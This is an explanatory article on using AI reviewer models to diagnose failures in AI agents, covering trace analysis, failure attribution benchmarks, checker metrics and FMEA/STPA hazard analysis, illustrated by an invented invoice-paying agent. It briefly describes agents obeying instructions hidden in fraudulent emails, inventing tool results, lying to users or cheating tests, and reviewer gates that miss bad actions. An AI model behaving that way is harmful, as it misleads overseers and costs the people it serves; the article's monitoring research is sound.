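# Using AI to Diagnose Failures in Other AI Systems, and Why a Tool Should Not Approve Its Own Work

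## Diagnostic AI: what it looks for and what it decides

Diagnostic AI is the use of one AI system to find faults in another. The system being examined is usually an agent, a large language model (LLM) that can act through tools such as a web browser, a mailbox or a payment system. The system that examines it is usually also an LLM. It reviews the agent's design, an action the agent proposes, or a record of what the agent did, and returns a verdict, often with reasons. Engineers use these verdicts to find what needs repair. Some companies also use them to automatically allow or block the agent's actions.

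The running example is an agent that pays a company's suppliers. It reads each invoice that arrives by email, looks for the matching purchase order, and pays if the two agree and the amount is under a set limit, say $5,000. Larger invoices go to a member of the finance staff. The agent will mostly get this right, but it can misread an amount, match an invoice to the wrong order, pay the same bill twice, or follow an instruction that a fraudster has hidden in an email.

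### The basic terms

Each of those mistakes is a *failure mode*, a specific way in which a system can go wrong. "The agent is unreliable" is too vague to count, because it doesn't identify anything an engineer could look for. Failure modes can be odd. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), a collection of agent runs in which annotators marked the errors by hand, describes an agent that said it would call a second agent to run a search, then wrote code that only printed the request on the screen.

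Most diagnosis relies on the *trace*, the full record of an agent's run, with its inputs, messages, tool calls and results. For one invoice, the trace would hold the email, the figures the agent took from the attachment, its query to the order database and the reply, any reasoning it wrote down, and the instruction to the payment system. Deshpande and colleagues collected 148 traces that follow OpenTelemetry, a common standard for software logs that divides a run into units called spans. The traces contain 1,987 spans, 575 of which have at least one error.

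A *diagnostic assistant* is an AI tool that reports likely or actual failures in another AI system and leaves the decision to someone else. For example, a tool might check last week's traces and flag three payments as apparent duplicates, leaving the accountant to decide whether to ask for the money back. *Reviewer model* is a broader term for any model that judges another model's output or action, regardless of how the verdict is used. A second LLM that compares a proposed payment with the email and the order is a reviewer model whether its answer goes to a clerk or to the payment system.

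A *gate* is a check whose verdict decides whether an action goes ahead. A gate does not have to involve AI. The $5,000 limit is a gate, and one line of ordinary code can enforce it. A reviewer model becomes a gate once software acts on its verdict. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool, which approves or denies the actions that OpenAI's coding agent Codex proposes to take outside its restricted workspace.

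### Three moments of use

Diagnosis can take place before a workflow runs, before a single action, or after a failure, and the evidence is different each time.

Before a workflow runs, a diagnostic assistant can examine only its design: the agent's instructions, tools, permissions and order of steps. An assistant with access to the invoice agent's design might point out that no step compares a new invoice with those already paid, or that nobody calls a supplier to confirm new bank details. Such a warning is easy to act on because no money has moved yet. But it is a prediction, and it is hard to judge afterwards whether it was right, because a fault that the engineers remove never gets the chance to occur.

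When a reviewer model checks a single concrete action, such as a payment of $4,200 to a particular account, it receives the request and some of what led up to it. The agent waits for the answer, and the money may be lost if that answer is wrong.

After a failure, people have the complete trace and know how the run ended, but they don't know the cause. *Failure attribution* means identifying the agent and the step that caused the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) bases this on a counterfactual test, in which a mistake is decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps accordingly, would have turned the failure into a success. If several mistakes pass the test, the earliest counts. For example, if the invoice agent pays the wrong supplier, the payment is the visible error, but the decisive mistake may be misreading an order number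 several steps earlier.

A tool that does well at one of these moments may do badly at another. Looking for the mistake in a run known to have failed is a different task from spotting one bad payment among hundreds of good ones before anyone has complained.

### Advice and approval

Suppose a reviewer model returns the verdict "probable duplicate, 90% confidence" for an invoice. If the verdict appears on an accountant's screen, it is advice. If the payment system automatically blocks the payment on that verdict, or releases the money on a verdict of "no problem found", the model has refused or approved the payment. The same model with the same wording can do either, depending on what the company has connected to its output. The difference matters most when the model misses something, because an accountant may still notice that the invoice looks familiar, while the payment system will pay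 it automatically.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports both arrangements in interviews with 20 teams that had agents in live or pilot use. In one case, an agent recommends actions on live computer systems and engineers carry them out. In others, a judge model gives each response a confidence score, and experts review the low-scoring responses, plus a random sample of the high-scoring ones as a continuing check. The paper correctly counts this as pairing the judge with human review, but high-scoring responses outside the sample apparently go out without anyone reading them, so the same judge advises on some responses and approves others.

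Some evidence suggests that advice helps the person who gets it. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) compares three ways of deciding whether a business agent had completed its task. For one agent, the judge model alone was right in 75.6% of cases, people alone in 67.9%, and the two together in 82.1%. The comparison is observational and has no confidence intervals, so chance may account for part of the gap. If the result is real, the people and the model made partly different mistakes, and a company that let the model decide alone would lose the accuracy gained by combining them.

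### Why developers gave this work to AI

People can read traces, and still do for the hardest cases, but traces are often very long. In the collection by Deshpande and colleagues, the average trace was about 287,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) for web research tasks and about 617,000 for software repair, as one widely used model family counts them. The longest was 7.5 million. Annotators spent 30 to 40 minutes on each trace, far too little time to read several hundred thousand tokens line by line, so even careful readers presumably skip a lot. A company whose agent handles a thousand invoices a day could not spend half an hour on the trace for each one. The longest traces were also several times larger than the models in the 2025 tests could take in at once.

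Reading the record of a failure is also difficult. Zhang and colleagues had three experts annotate 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents. The experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, a combined total of roughly 27 minutes per failure, and marked between 15% and 30% of their answers as uncertain. To judge one step, they sometimes had to revisit the websites an agent had used and work out whether the information was missing or the agent had failed to retrieve it.

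Zhang and colleagues name "LLM-as-a-judge", a method for evaluating chatbots, as the inspiration for automating failure attribution. Chatbot developers needed to know which of two answers people would prefer, but *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes asking people as "exceptionally slow and costly". Zheng and colleagues instead gave the question and both answers to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, and asked it to pick the better one and explain why. Its choices agreed with human choices more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. However, agreement about which chat answer people prefer is weak evidence that a model can find one wrong step in a long trace, which is a matter of fact rather than taste.

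By 2026 the practice is common, although the surveys cover fairly specific groups. Of the 31 practitioners who told Pan and colleagues how they evaluate their deployed agents, 74% had people check the outputs, 52% used an LLM as a judge and 42% used fixed rules. They could choose more than one answer. LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, a late-2025 survey with 1,340 responses, reports that 59.8% of organisations that run evaluations use human review and 53.3% use an LLM judge. LangChain sells software for tracing and evaluating agents, and 63% of its respondents work in technology, so the share across all firms with agents may well be lower.

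The largest visible use of such review is in software development. Programmers on the code-hosting site GitHub submit changes as pull requests, proposals that wait for someone to accept them. According to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, its own AI reviewer now accounts for more than one in five code reviews on the site, after growing tenfold since its launch in April 2025. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had written for popular projects. Only 12,975 had any recorded review, and in 58.77% of those the reviewers were all agents. Maintainers may have read some pull requests without leaving a comment, so these counts do not prove that no person looked at them. A review comment serves as advice only if someone considers it before accepting the change.

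*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) lists Copilot, Codex, Gemini Code Assist and Amazon Q among the agents that both write and review code. This makes self-approval, where the system that proposes an output can also put it into effect, a practical concern, although it does not by itself mean that any of these agents approves its own changes.

### Measuring a checker

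A checker can let a bad case through or stop a good one, and a single percentage doesn't show how often it makes each mistake. Suppose the company runs a reviewer model over 1,000 proposed payments, and an auditor later finds that 20 were bad. The counts below are invented for illustration.

| | Reviewer flags it | Reviewer passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad payment | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Good payment | 49 | 931 | 980 |
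| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are bad (20 of 1,000, or 2%). The *false-negative rate*, or miss rate, is the share of bad cases that the checker lets through (4 of 20, or 20%). *Recall* is the share of bad cases it catches (16 of 20, or 80%), which equals one minus the false-negative rate. The *false-positive rate* is the share of good cases it flags (49 of 980, or 5%). *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are bad (16 of 65, or about 25%).

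Recall and precision are easy to mix up because the same 16 payments are the numerator of both. The auditor needs recall to know how much fraud and error the reviewer missed, while precision matters to the clerk who has to deal with the flags. In this case, three quarters of the flags are false alarms, even though the reviewer wrongly flags only one good payment in twenty.

These definitions treat the bad case as the thing to detect, but some studies do the opposite. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* counts a completed task as the positive case, so its recall of 53.8% for the judge alone is the share of successes that the judge recognised, not the share of failures it detected.

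Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 94.7% in the table (16 plus 931, out of 1,000). That sounds good until one notices that a reviewer which passed every payment would score 98%. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by measuring agreement beyond chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 0.947, and p_e is the agreement expected if the reviewer flagged the same number of payments at random. The reviewer flags 6.5% of payments and 2% are bad, so p_e is 0.065 × 0.02 + 0.935 × 0.98 = 0.9176. Kappa is 0.0294 / 0.0824, or about 0.36. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The reviewer that passes everything would score 0. Researchers also use kappa to report how closely two human annotators agree.

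Many reviewer models return a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which a payment is flagged. A lower threshold catches more bad payments but also stops more good ones. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the score separates good cases from bad across all thresholds. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting as half. The example has 20 × 980 = 19,600 pairs of one bad and one good payment. If the bad payment scored higher in 17,640 of them and there were no ties, the AUROC would be 0.90. A score no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect score has an AUROC of 1. The AUROC can't be calculated from the table, which records the verdicts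 at only one threshold. Nor can the company work out from the AUROC alone how many bad payments will get through, because that depends on the threshold it sets.

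## Classifying failures after they happen

An engineer who opens the trace of a failed run has two jobs. The first is to name the type of failure, such as "misread a document" or "skipped a check", so that the company can count failures across hundreds of runs and see which types recur. The second is to find the step that caused this particular failure, because that is the step to repair. A tool can do one job well and the other badly. For example, it may correctly report that the invoice agent misread a document but identify the wrong document.

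### Naming the type

The best-known list of failure types is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) present in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* It covers systems in which several LLM agents divide a task among themselves, for example a programmer, a tester and a reviewer. To build the list, expert annotators read traces from popular multi-agent frameworks (150 traces, according to the paper's conference version), noted what had gone wrong in each, and grouped the notes into candidate failure modes. The annotators then labelled some of the same traces separately, compared their answers, and rewrote the definitions wherever they had disagreed.

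They ended with 14 failure modes in three categories. The examples from the invoice system are invented.

| Category | Some of its failure modes | In an invoice system |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification, repeating finished steps, not recognising when to stop | The agent looks up the same order again and again |
| Misalignment between agents | Withholding information, ignoring another agent's input, failing to ask for clarification | One agent sees that a supplier has changed banks and does not tell the agent that pays |
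| Task verification | Stopping too early, checking incompletely, checking incorrectly | A checking agent compares the amounts but not the suppliers |

System design accounts for the largest share of the failures that Cemri and colleagues recorded, more than 40%, and verification accounts for the smallest. But verification failures can be the hardest to notice, because the run looks finished. In one case, a team of coding agents wrote a chess program that passed superficial checks, such as compiling, but had bugs that testing it against the rules of chess would have exposed.

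To label traces automatically, the researchers gave o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, the definitions and some worked examples, and had it mark which modes were present in each trace. Its marks matched those of the human annotators 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 74% agreement, since any one mode is absent from most traces. If o1 marked modes about as often as the people did, it missed roughly a fifth of the failures they had marked. That is accurate enough to find which modes are common in a large collection, but not to rely on the label for a single trace without checking it. By comparison, people who applied the taxonomy to systems that weren't used to build it agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.79.

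The list also doesn't suit every kind of system. In the systems behind MAST, agents share a workspace and an orchestrator, a component that assigns the work. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that belong to different parties and keep their own records, as would happen if the invoice agent negotiated with a supplier's agent. Three MAST modes do not arise there, including step repetition, the most frequent in the original data. Other failures have no MAST equivalent, such as when nobody discovers a useful capability in another agent. A company that adopts a published taxonomy should therefore expect some failures to fit none of its labels.

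A failure can also fit several labels. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows more than one label per failure because several causes may interact. If a test accepts only one answer, a model that names a different but genuine problem will get no credit.

### Naming and locating every error

The TRAIL benchmark, for which Deshpande and colleagues collected the traces, is a much harder test than MAST. A model has to list every error in a trace, categorize each one, and give the span where it occurred, while a MAST annotator only has to say whether a failure mode occurs somewhere in the trace.

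Its categories fall into three areas. Reasoning errors include inventing the result of a tool call, misinterpreting a retrieved document, choosing the wrong tool, and producing badly formatted output. System execution errors come from the system's environment, such as a missing password or a service that refuses further requests. Planning and coordination errors include losing track of earlier instructions, repeating the same call, and drifting from the goal. MAST is of little use for classifying execution errors because it focuses on how agents reason and cooperate.

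The annotators found 841 errors in the 148 traces, or 5.7 per trace. About 42% of them (353) were formatting errors or failures to follow instructions. The annotators rated about 44% of these as low impact, while failures of outside services were rare but could be very hard to recover from. An engineering team that fixed the most common types of error first would spend much of its time on minor faults.

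Reviewers rechecked the labels on 63 of the traces and changed 5.63% of the spans in the software traces and 5.31% in the web research traces. Deshpande and colleagues interpret this as high agreement. It is weaker evidence than the kappa for MAST, because a reviewer who starts from someone else's label is likely to leave doubtful labels unchanged.

The models of early 2025 did poorly. The best of the eight, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, located 54.6% of the errors in the web research traces, but it gave both the right place and the right category for only 18.3%. On the software traces it got both right for 5.0%, and three of the models could not run because the traces were too long. Scores generally fell as traces grew, and they varied widely by category. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, of 0.70 at recognising that an agent had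 drifted from its goal, while nearly every model scored zero on lost context. A lost instruction may be hard to spot because it can be hundreds of thousands of tokens away from the action that breaks it.

Some of this weakness came from the way researchers presented the traces. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* describes a framework that has a model judge each span separately instead of reading the whole trace at once. The paper reports up to 3.5 times the location accuracy of the strongest earlier methods, and up to 12.5 times the joint accuracy. The same model located errors several times more accurately inside the framework than when it read the whole trace. The 2025 figures therefore understate what the models could do, though these gains are multiples of low starting scores and don't show that the problem is solved.

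### What counts as the cause

A trace with six errors in it may have failed because of only one. Zhang and colleagues turn the counterfactual test for a decisive mistake into a formula. Let τ be the run, and let Z(τ) be 1 if it fails and 0 if it succeeds. Correct agent *i*'s mistake at step *t*, and call the new run τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾. The mistake is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾) = 0.

The smallest such *t* is the decisive step.

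The following invented trace shows how this works. The invoice system now has four agents. A cleaning company, Ashdown, has sent a bill for $1,200 against order 7163.

| Step | Agent | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reader | Tries to open the invoice, and the file service times out |
| 2 | Reader | Tries again, and the file opens |
| 3 | Reader | Records "Ashdown Cleaning, $1,200, order 7136" |
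| 4 | Matcher | Looks up order 7136 and gets an order for $1,200 from Ashford Glass |
| 5 | Checker | Writes "amounts agree, clear to pay" |
| 6 | Payer | Sends $1,200 to Ashford Glass |
| 7 | Payer | Reports the Ashdown invoice as paid |

Under the rule of Zhang and colleagues, the decisive error is at step 3, where the reader swapped two digits. The timeout at step 1 was the first visible error, but the reader would still have swapped the digits if the file had opened at once. Step 4 is not a mistake, since the matcher looked up the number it received. The finance staff will notice the payment at step 6, and correcting it would also have saved the run, but it came after step 3.

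An annotator could still reasonably object, because the company put a checker in the system to catch slips like this one, and the checker had two different supplier names in its input. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supports this objection by defining the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. An early mistake doesn't count while a later component is still supposed to catch it. Under that definition, the blame moves to the checker at step 5.

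The two answers lead to different repairs. One engineer would improve how the reader extracts numbers, while the other would tell the checker to compare suppliers as well as amounts. The choice may also depend on the checker's instructions, which aren't in the table. If the instructions were to compare only the amounts, the checker worked as instructed, but an annotator who can't see them has to guess.

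Some disagreement among annotators is a matter of definition, and more care would not remove it. Even with complete traces and a written rule, Chen and colleagues' annotators reached first-round agreement of 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale as kappa. They settled the uncertain cases by discussion.

### Three ways of searching a log

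Zhang and colleagues used their annotated failures, a collection named Who&When, to test three ways for an LLM to find the decisive error.

*All at once* is the simplest method. The model receives the task and the complete log and names the agent and the step in a single answer.

In the *step by step* method, the model reads the log one step at a time, checks each step for a mistake, and stops at the first one it finds. On the invoice trace, it might stop at the harmless timeout. If it got past that, it might miss the mistake in step 3, because the number 7136 looks normal without the original invoice to compare it with.

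In a *binary search*, the model predicts whether the mistake is in the first or second half of the log, then receives only that half, and repeats this until one step is left. A log of 128 steps takes seven predictions. But one wrong prediction permanently discards the step with the mistake, and the model has the most to read when it makes the early predictions.

The headline result from 2025, 53.5% accuracy on the agent and 14.2% on the step, combines figures from two different methods. The table gives unweighted averages of the published results for GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024, on both kinds of system in the collection, with and without access to the correct answer to the task.

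| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% |

Reading the whole log at once helps the model identify which agent caused the failure, but it then does worse than chance at finding the step where the error occurred. Going through the log step by step finds that step more often, though only a little more often than chance. On the longer logs, step accuracy rose from 7.9% with the step-by-step method alone to 12.3% when the model first named the agent from the whole log and then went through that agent's steps one by one. This combined method used about 149,000 tokens per case, nearly nine times as many as reading the log once.

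All three methods did much worse on long logs, and on those with 93 to 130 steps they almost never found the right step. In tests with a small open model, *Who Broke the System?* (2026) found that many predictions on the longer logs were more than 30 steps off. An engineer doesn't always need the exact step, though, because an approximate answer can still reduce how much of the log they have to read. When Zhang and colleagues accepted any answer within five steps of the true one, the all-at-once method was right on 43.1% of the longer logs.

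The same methods were more useful for finding patterns across runs. In the logs of one hand-built system, all three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that caused the most failures. Errors on individual runs can partly cancel out in a total, so a company could use the total to decide which agent to rebuild even if it could not trust the verdict on any one run.

### Better traces and better labels

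The logs in Who&When record what each agent produced, but not everything it received. Chen and colleagues judged that for at least 21% of the failures in Who&When, a developer could not reliably identify the cause from the outputs alone. They collected 220 new failures from three systems with the full inputs: each agent's instructions, the messages it could see, and the results its tools returned. In the invoice example, full inputs would let a developer check "7136" against the invoice it came from.

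On these traces, an LLM agent that could look up parts of the record as needed correctly identified the agent at fault in 65.9% of cases and the step where the failure occurred in 30.3%. When the researchers hid the inputs and the description of the system, accuracy on the step fell to 17%. The paper reports this difference as a 76% relative improvement. The absolute gain is about 13 percentage points, which is still large for a change that doesn't require a better model. Companies that build their own agents can usually record this information, so it makes sense to start before the first serious failure.

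Chen and colleagues also let the diagnosing agent rerun the failed system from a suspect step to test the effect of a change. This raised step accuracy to 33.3%. Both figures assume that the tool has the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, they drop to 26.1% and 27.6%, and a company investigating a new kind of failure may well not have it.

Some failures remained hard to trace even when everything was recorded. In Magentic-One, step accuracy was 52% when the decisive step fell in the last third of the run and 8% when it fell in the first third. A bad plan at the start may look reasonable until a later step goes wrong, and by then there are more obvious possible causes.

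Another line of work tries to replace human judgement about the cause with experiments. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) produces its labels in two ways. In *counterfactual replay*, a model receives a failed run and the correct solution. Starting from the first step, it proposes a small correction at each step that does not give the solution away, and the system runs again from there. The first step whose correction turns failure into success becomes the label. In *fault injection*, the researchers take a successful run, corrupt one action, and let the rest run again. If the run now fails, they know the corrupted action caused the failure. With the invoice agent, they could swap two digits in the order number of a correct payment.

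These methods yielded more than 2,000 labelled failures, compared with 184 in Who&When. The researchers used them to train a small model that beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on Who&When by up to 18.18%. They also passed the model's diagnoses back to existing multi-agent systems, whose performance then improved by 4.8% to 14.2%. The second result is arguably more important, since the purpose of a diagnosis is to help with the repair.

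Replay can point to the wrong cause because LLMs do not give the same output every time. In the invoice trace, if the system runs again from step 1 with the timeout fixed, the reader might happen to copy the order number correctly, which would make the timeout look like the cause. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) deals with this by resampling a step and measuring how the distribution of outcomes shifts, instead of relying on a single rerun. This takes more runs, and it is only possible where rerunning the system is safe. A company can't send real payments again to find out why one went wrong, so it would need a realistic test copy of its systems.

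Fault injection avoids the argument about causes, but the faults researchers invent may be simpler than the ones agents produce on their own. Its great advantage is that researchers can compare runs with and without faults. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) provides 275 controlled runs from five systems, covering ten types of fault as well as fault-free runs. The fault-free runs let researchers count a tool's false alarms, which they can't do with Who&When because every log in it is a known failure.

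### Results with 2026 models

The newest models do much better on the original test. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and three of Anthropic's Claude models on Who&When logs. The short logs average 9 steps and the long ones 29.

| Model | Short logs: agent | Short logs: step | Long logs: agent | Long logs: step |
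|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

GPT-4o's best step accuracy in 2025 was 25.5% on the short logs and 8.8% on the long ones. A diagnostic assistant built on one of the 2026 models would find the decisive step in about half of short failures and a little over a third of long ones. That accuracy is useful for suggesting where to look first, but far too low for software that would change the system automatically based on the answer.

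The comparison is rough, because the percentages are consistent with a test set of only 63 short logs and 28 long ones. Each long log counts for 3.6 percentage points, so Opus 4.8 leads Opus 5 there by a single case. The 95% confidence interval around Opus 4.8's 39.3% runs from about 24% to 58%. The logs and their labels have also been public since 2025, so the training data of some newer models may include them. However, a perfect score is probably unattainable, because Chen and colleagues found many of these failures ambiguous.

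Zheng, Wu and colleagues trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to pick out the decisive step using small open models. For one model with 7 billion parameters, the probe was right on 47.6% of the short logs, while the best of three ways of prompting the same model got 14.3%. The researchers conclude that the model contains information about the decisive step that does not reach its answer. This is plausible, but unlike the prompted model, the probe learned from labelled examples, so some of the gap could come from it learning which steps this collection's annotators tend to blame.

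Newer methods show the same imbalance. The method in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) traces how a mistake spreads from agent to agent. It has the best step accuracy of the methods the paper compares on Who&When, but all of them are still markedly better at identifying the agent than the step.

### Searching many transcripts

Failure attribution starts from a run that someone already knows went wrong. Other tools search large sets of transcripts for behaviour that nobody has reported, such as an agent lying to a user or cheating on a test. Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, lets a researcher describe a behaviour in ordinary words and uses an LLM to look for it. Inspect Scout does similar work on the logs of Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute. Petri, which Anthropic released in 2025,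 also creates the transcripts. One model puts a target model through invented situations, and another scores what the target did. All three tools save a lot of reading, but a count of "deceptive" transcripts means little until someone has compared the tool's labels with those of human readers. A tool that matches human readers on one behaviour may not match them on the next, just as the models that Deshpande and colleagues tested did well on some error categories and scored zero on others. For each new question, the user has to read a sample of the transcripts that the tool flagged and a sample of those it passed over, because only the second sample can reveal what it missed.

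## Flagging risks in a workflow before it runs

Before a workflow runs, a reviewer can examine only its design, because there is no trace yet. For the invoice agent, the design consists of its written instructions, the tools it can call (the mailbox, the order database and the payment system), what each tool permits, the path data takes between them, and the points where a person must approve something. Reviewing the design can show that two features are dangerous together even if each is harmless alone, but it can't show how often the agent will misread an invoice.

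Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, give the example of a calendar agent with three tools, which list events, change events and send email. When a new appointment clashes with a meeting, the agent moves the meeting and notifies the other people invited. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease, and the agent mentions the treatment in its email to colleagues. Every tool worked properly, but anyone who had mapped the data flows beforehand could have seen that private details could reach the email tool.

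Doshi and colleagues propose finding such paths systematically by labeling every tool with what it can do, whether its data is confidential, and whether its output is verified or untrusted. Ordinary software can then compare the labels and apply one of four rules to each path: block it, require it, allow it, or ask the user. In the invoice system, email is untrusted and the payment tool moves money, so someone should confirm any new account number that arrives by email before it reaches the payment tool.

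They tested the idea by modelling the calendar agent in Alloy, a language for describing systems in formal logic. Alloy's analyser checks every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. It quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the rules were absent. Adding the rules eliminated these leaks and still allowed ordinary rescheduling. An LLM reviewer can't offer such a guarantee, but the guarantee covers only the hazards that someone wrote down as rules, and it fails if a label is wrong.

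Most developers don't get this kind of help. According to *Composing Verifiable Conceptual Models via Building Blocks* (2026), widely used agent frameworks, including those from Anthropic and OpenAI, rely mainly on safeguards that act during a run and do little to identify unsafe combinations during design. In any framework, someone still has to think of the hazards. Researchers have tried to get LLMs to do this using two methods that safety engineers already used for cars, aircraft and industrial equipment.

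### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) goes through a system one part at a time:

1. List the components.
2. For each component, list the ways it can fail.
3. Work out what each failure would do to the rest of the system.
4. Rate how severe the effect is, how likely the failure is, and how hard it would be to detect in time.
5. Rank the failures and decide what to do about the worst.

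Many versions rate severity, likelihood and detection difficulty from 1 to 10 and multiply the three ratings into a risk priority number. For example, an analyst might rate "pays a fraudster's account" 9, 3 and 8, which gives 216, and "misreads an amount" 4, 6 and 3, which gives 72. The fraud then looks three times as urgent. But if its likelihood should have been 1, both risks would score 72. To rate that likelihood accurately, the analyst would need to know how many fraudulent emails the company receives, which a written description of the workflow doesn't include.

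*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts the method to AI by linking each failure mode to its typical causes, the signals that would reveal it, and the controls that would limit it. The causes include problems outside the model, such as a tool whose interface changes or staff who don't know whom to alert. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) rates severity by four criteria: how far the harm could spread, whether anyone can reverse it, how independently the agent is acting at that point, and whether anyone could notice before the harm occurs. Its ratings are illustrative judgements that nobody has validated against real failures.

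An LLM can draft the failure modes and their effects, and some tools also use it to generate the ratings. *FMEA Builder* (Lynch, Lorenzi et al., 2024) describes an IBM system that drafts FMEA documents for industrial equipment under an expert's supervision. The models tested correctly generated over half of a document's key content, which saves typing but leaves the expert a lot to correct or add. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review of this research, concludes that LLMs speed up the writing and suggest failures that analysts had not listed, but that their ratings are inconsistent and need a person to check them.

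The invoice agent shows why the ratings are the weak part. This invented table shows what a tool could produce from a one-page description of the workflow.

| Failure mode | Effect | What a tool could infer from the description | What it could not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays the same invoice twice | The company has to ask for its money back | No step compares a new invoice with those already paid | Whether the bank rejects duplicates, and how often suppliers resend invoices |
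| Pays a fraudster's account | The money is probably gone | Outsiders can write to the mailbox, and nobody confirms new bank details | How many fraudulent emails arrive, and whether staff phone suppliers out of habit |
| Misreads an amount or order number | The wrong sum or the wrong supplier | The only check is a comparison with the purchase order | How often the model misreads this company's scanned invoices |
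| Pays a large bill in several small parts | Nobody reviews the large bill | The $5,000 limit applies to each invoice separately | Whether any supplier splits bills, and whether an accountant looks at monthly totals |
| A person approves a large invoice without reading it | A bad payment goes out with a signature on it | A member of staff must approve anything over the limit | How many requests that person gets, and how carefully they read them |

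The third column mostly covers missing steps, which a careful reader of the description can find. The fourth covers habits, frequencies and other systems, which determine the likelihood rating and much of the detection rating. A model that rates these failures without that information is guessing.

### System-theoretic process analysis

FMEA starts from a part that fails. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which grew out of the work of the engineer Nancy Leveson, starts from the observation that many accidents happen while every part works as designed, as in the calendar example. It therefore looks at who controls what. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, set out five steps, here with invented examples from the invoice system:

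1. Define the losses and hazards. The company could lose money, and the hazard is a payment for a bill that it doesn't owe.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who gives instructions to what and what information comes back. The agent instructs the payment system, and the payment system returns a confirmation.
3. Identify the *unsafe control actions*, the instructions that would be dangerous in some situation.
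4. Find the causes of each one. The agent might pay a bill twice because the first confirmation arrived late and it tried again.
5. Turn the causes into safety requirements, such as "check the payment record before any second attempt".

In the third step, the analyst asks a fixed set of questions about each instruction. What happens if the controller doesn't give it, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it too early or too late, stops it too soon, or continues it too long? For "pay this invoice", a missing instruction could lead a supplier to stop deliveries, and an early one could result in payment for goods that never arrive. If the agent can set up recurring payments, one of them might continue after the contract ends.

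These questions are easy to turn into prompts, so most researchers use an LLM for this step. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) proposes using an LLM to help with the unsafe control actions and the scenarios behind them. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) have the model write every part of the analysis, including the losses and the control structure. Their software then creates a blank entry for each combination of controller, instruction and type of unsafe action. The model must fill in each entry or explain why it doesn't apply, so it can't accidentally skip one.

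Tetteh and colleagues describe this as completeness by construction, but the analysis is only as complete as the control structure, which the model also wrote. If the model leaves out an accountant who can raise the payment limit, the software won't create any entries for them. The tool also runs eight automatic checks, including ones for vague wording and unverified citations of standards, and it won't produce a PDF until the analysis passes or an engineer writes a reason for overriding them. These checks catch sloppy documents, but a clearly worded hazard can still pass when it is wrong.

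### Comparisons with experts and known flaws

Early results were mixed even on simple systems. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) described three versions of a water heater to ChatGPT and asked it 78 questions based on the standard STPA phrases. The two researchers, both experienced with the method, marked every word of the answers. They found correct and useful text in 64% of the answers and incorrect text in 59%. In one answer, ChatGPT correctly wrote that opening the inflow valve too early would not overheat the water, but wrongly added that the valve doesn't affect the temperature at all. The incorrect share of the text rose from about 11% for the simplest heater to 36% for the most complex. This is a bad sign for agent workflows with many tools, although today's models are far stronger than the ChatGPT of early 2023.

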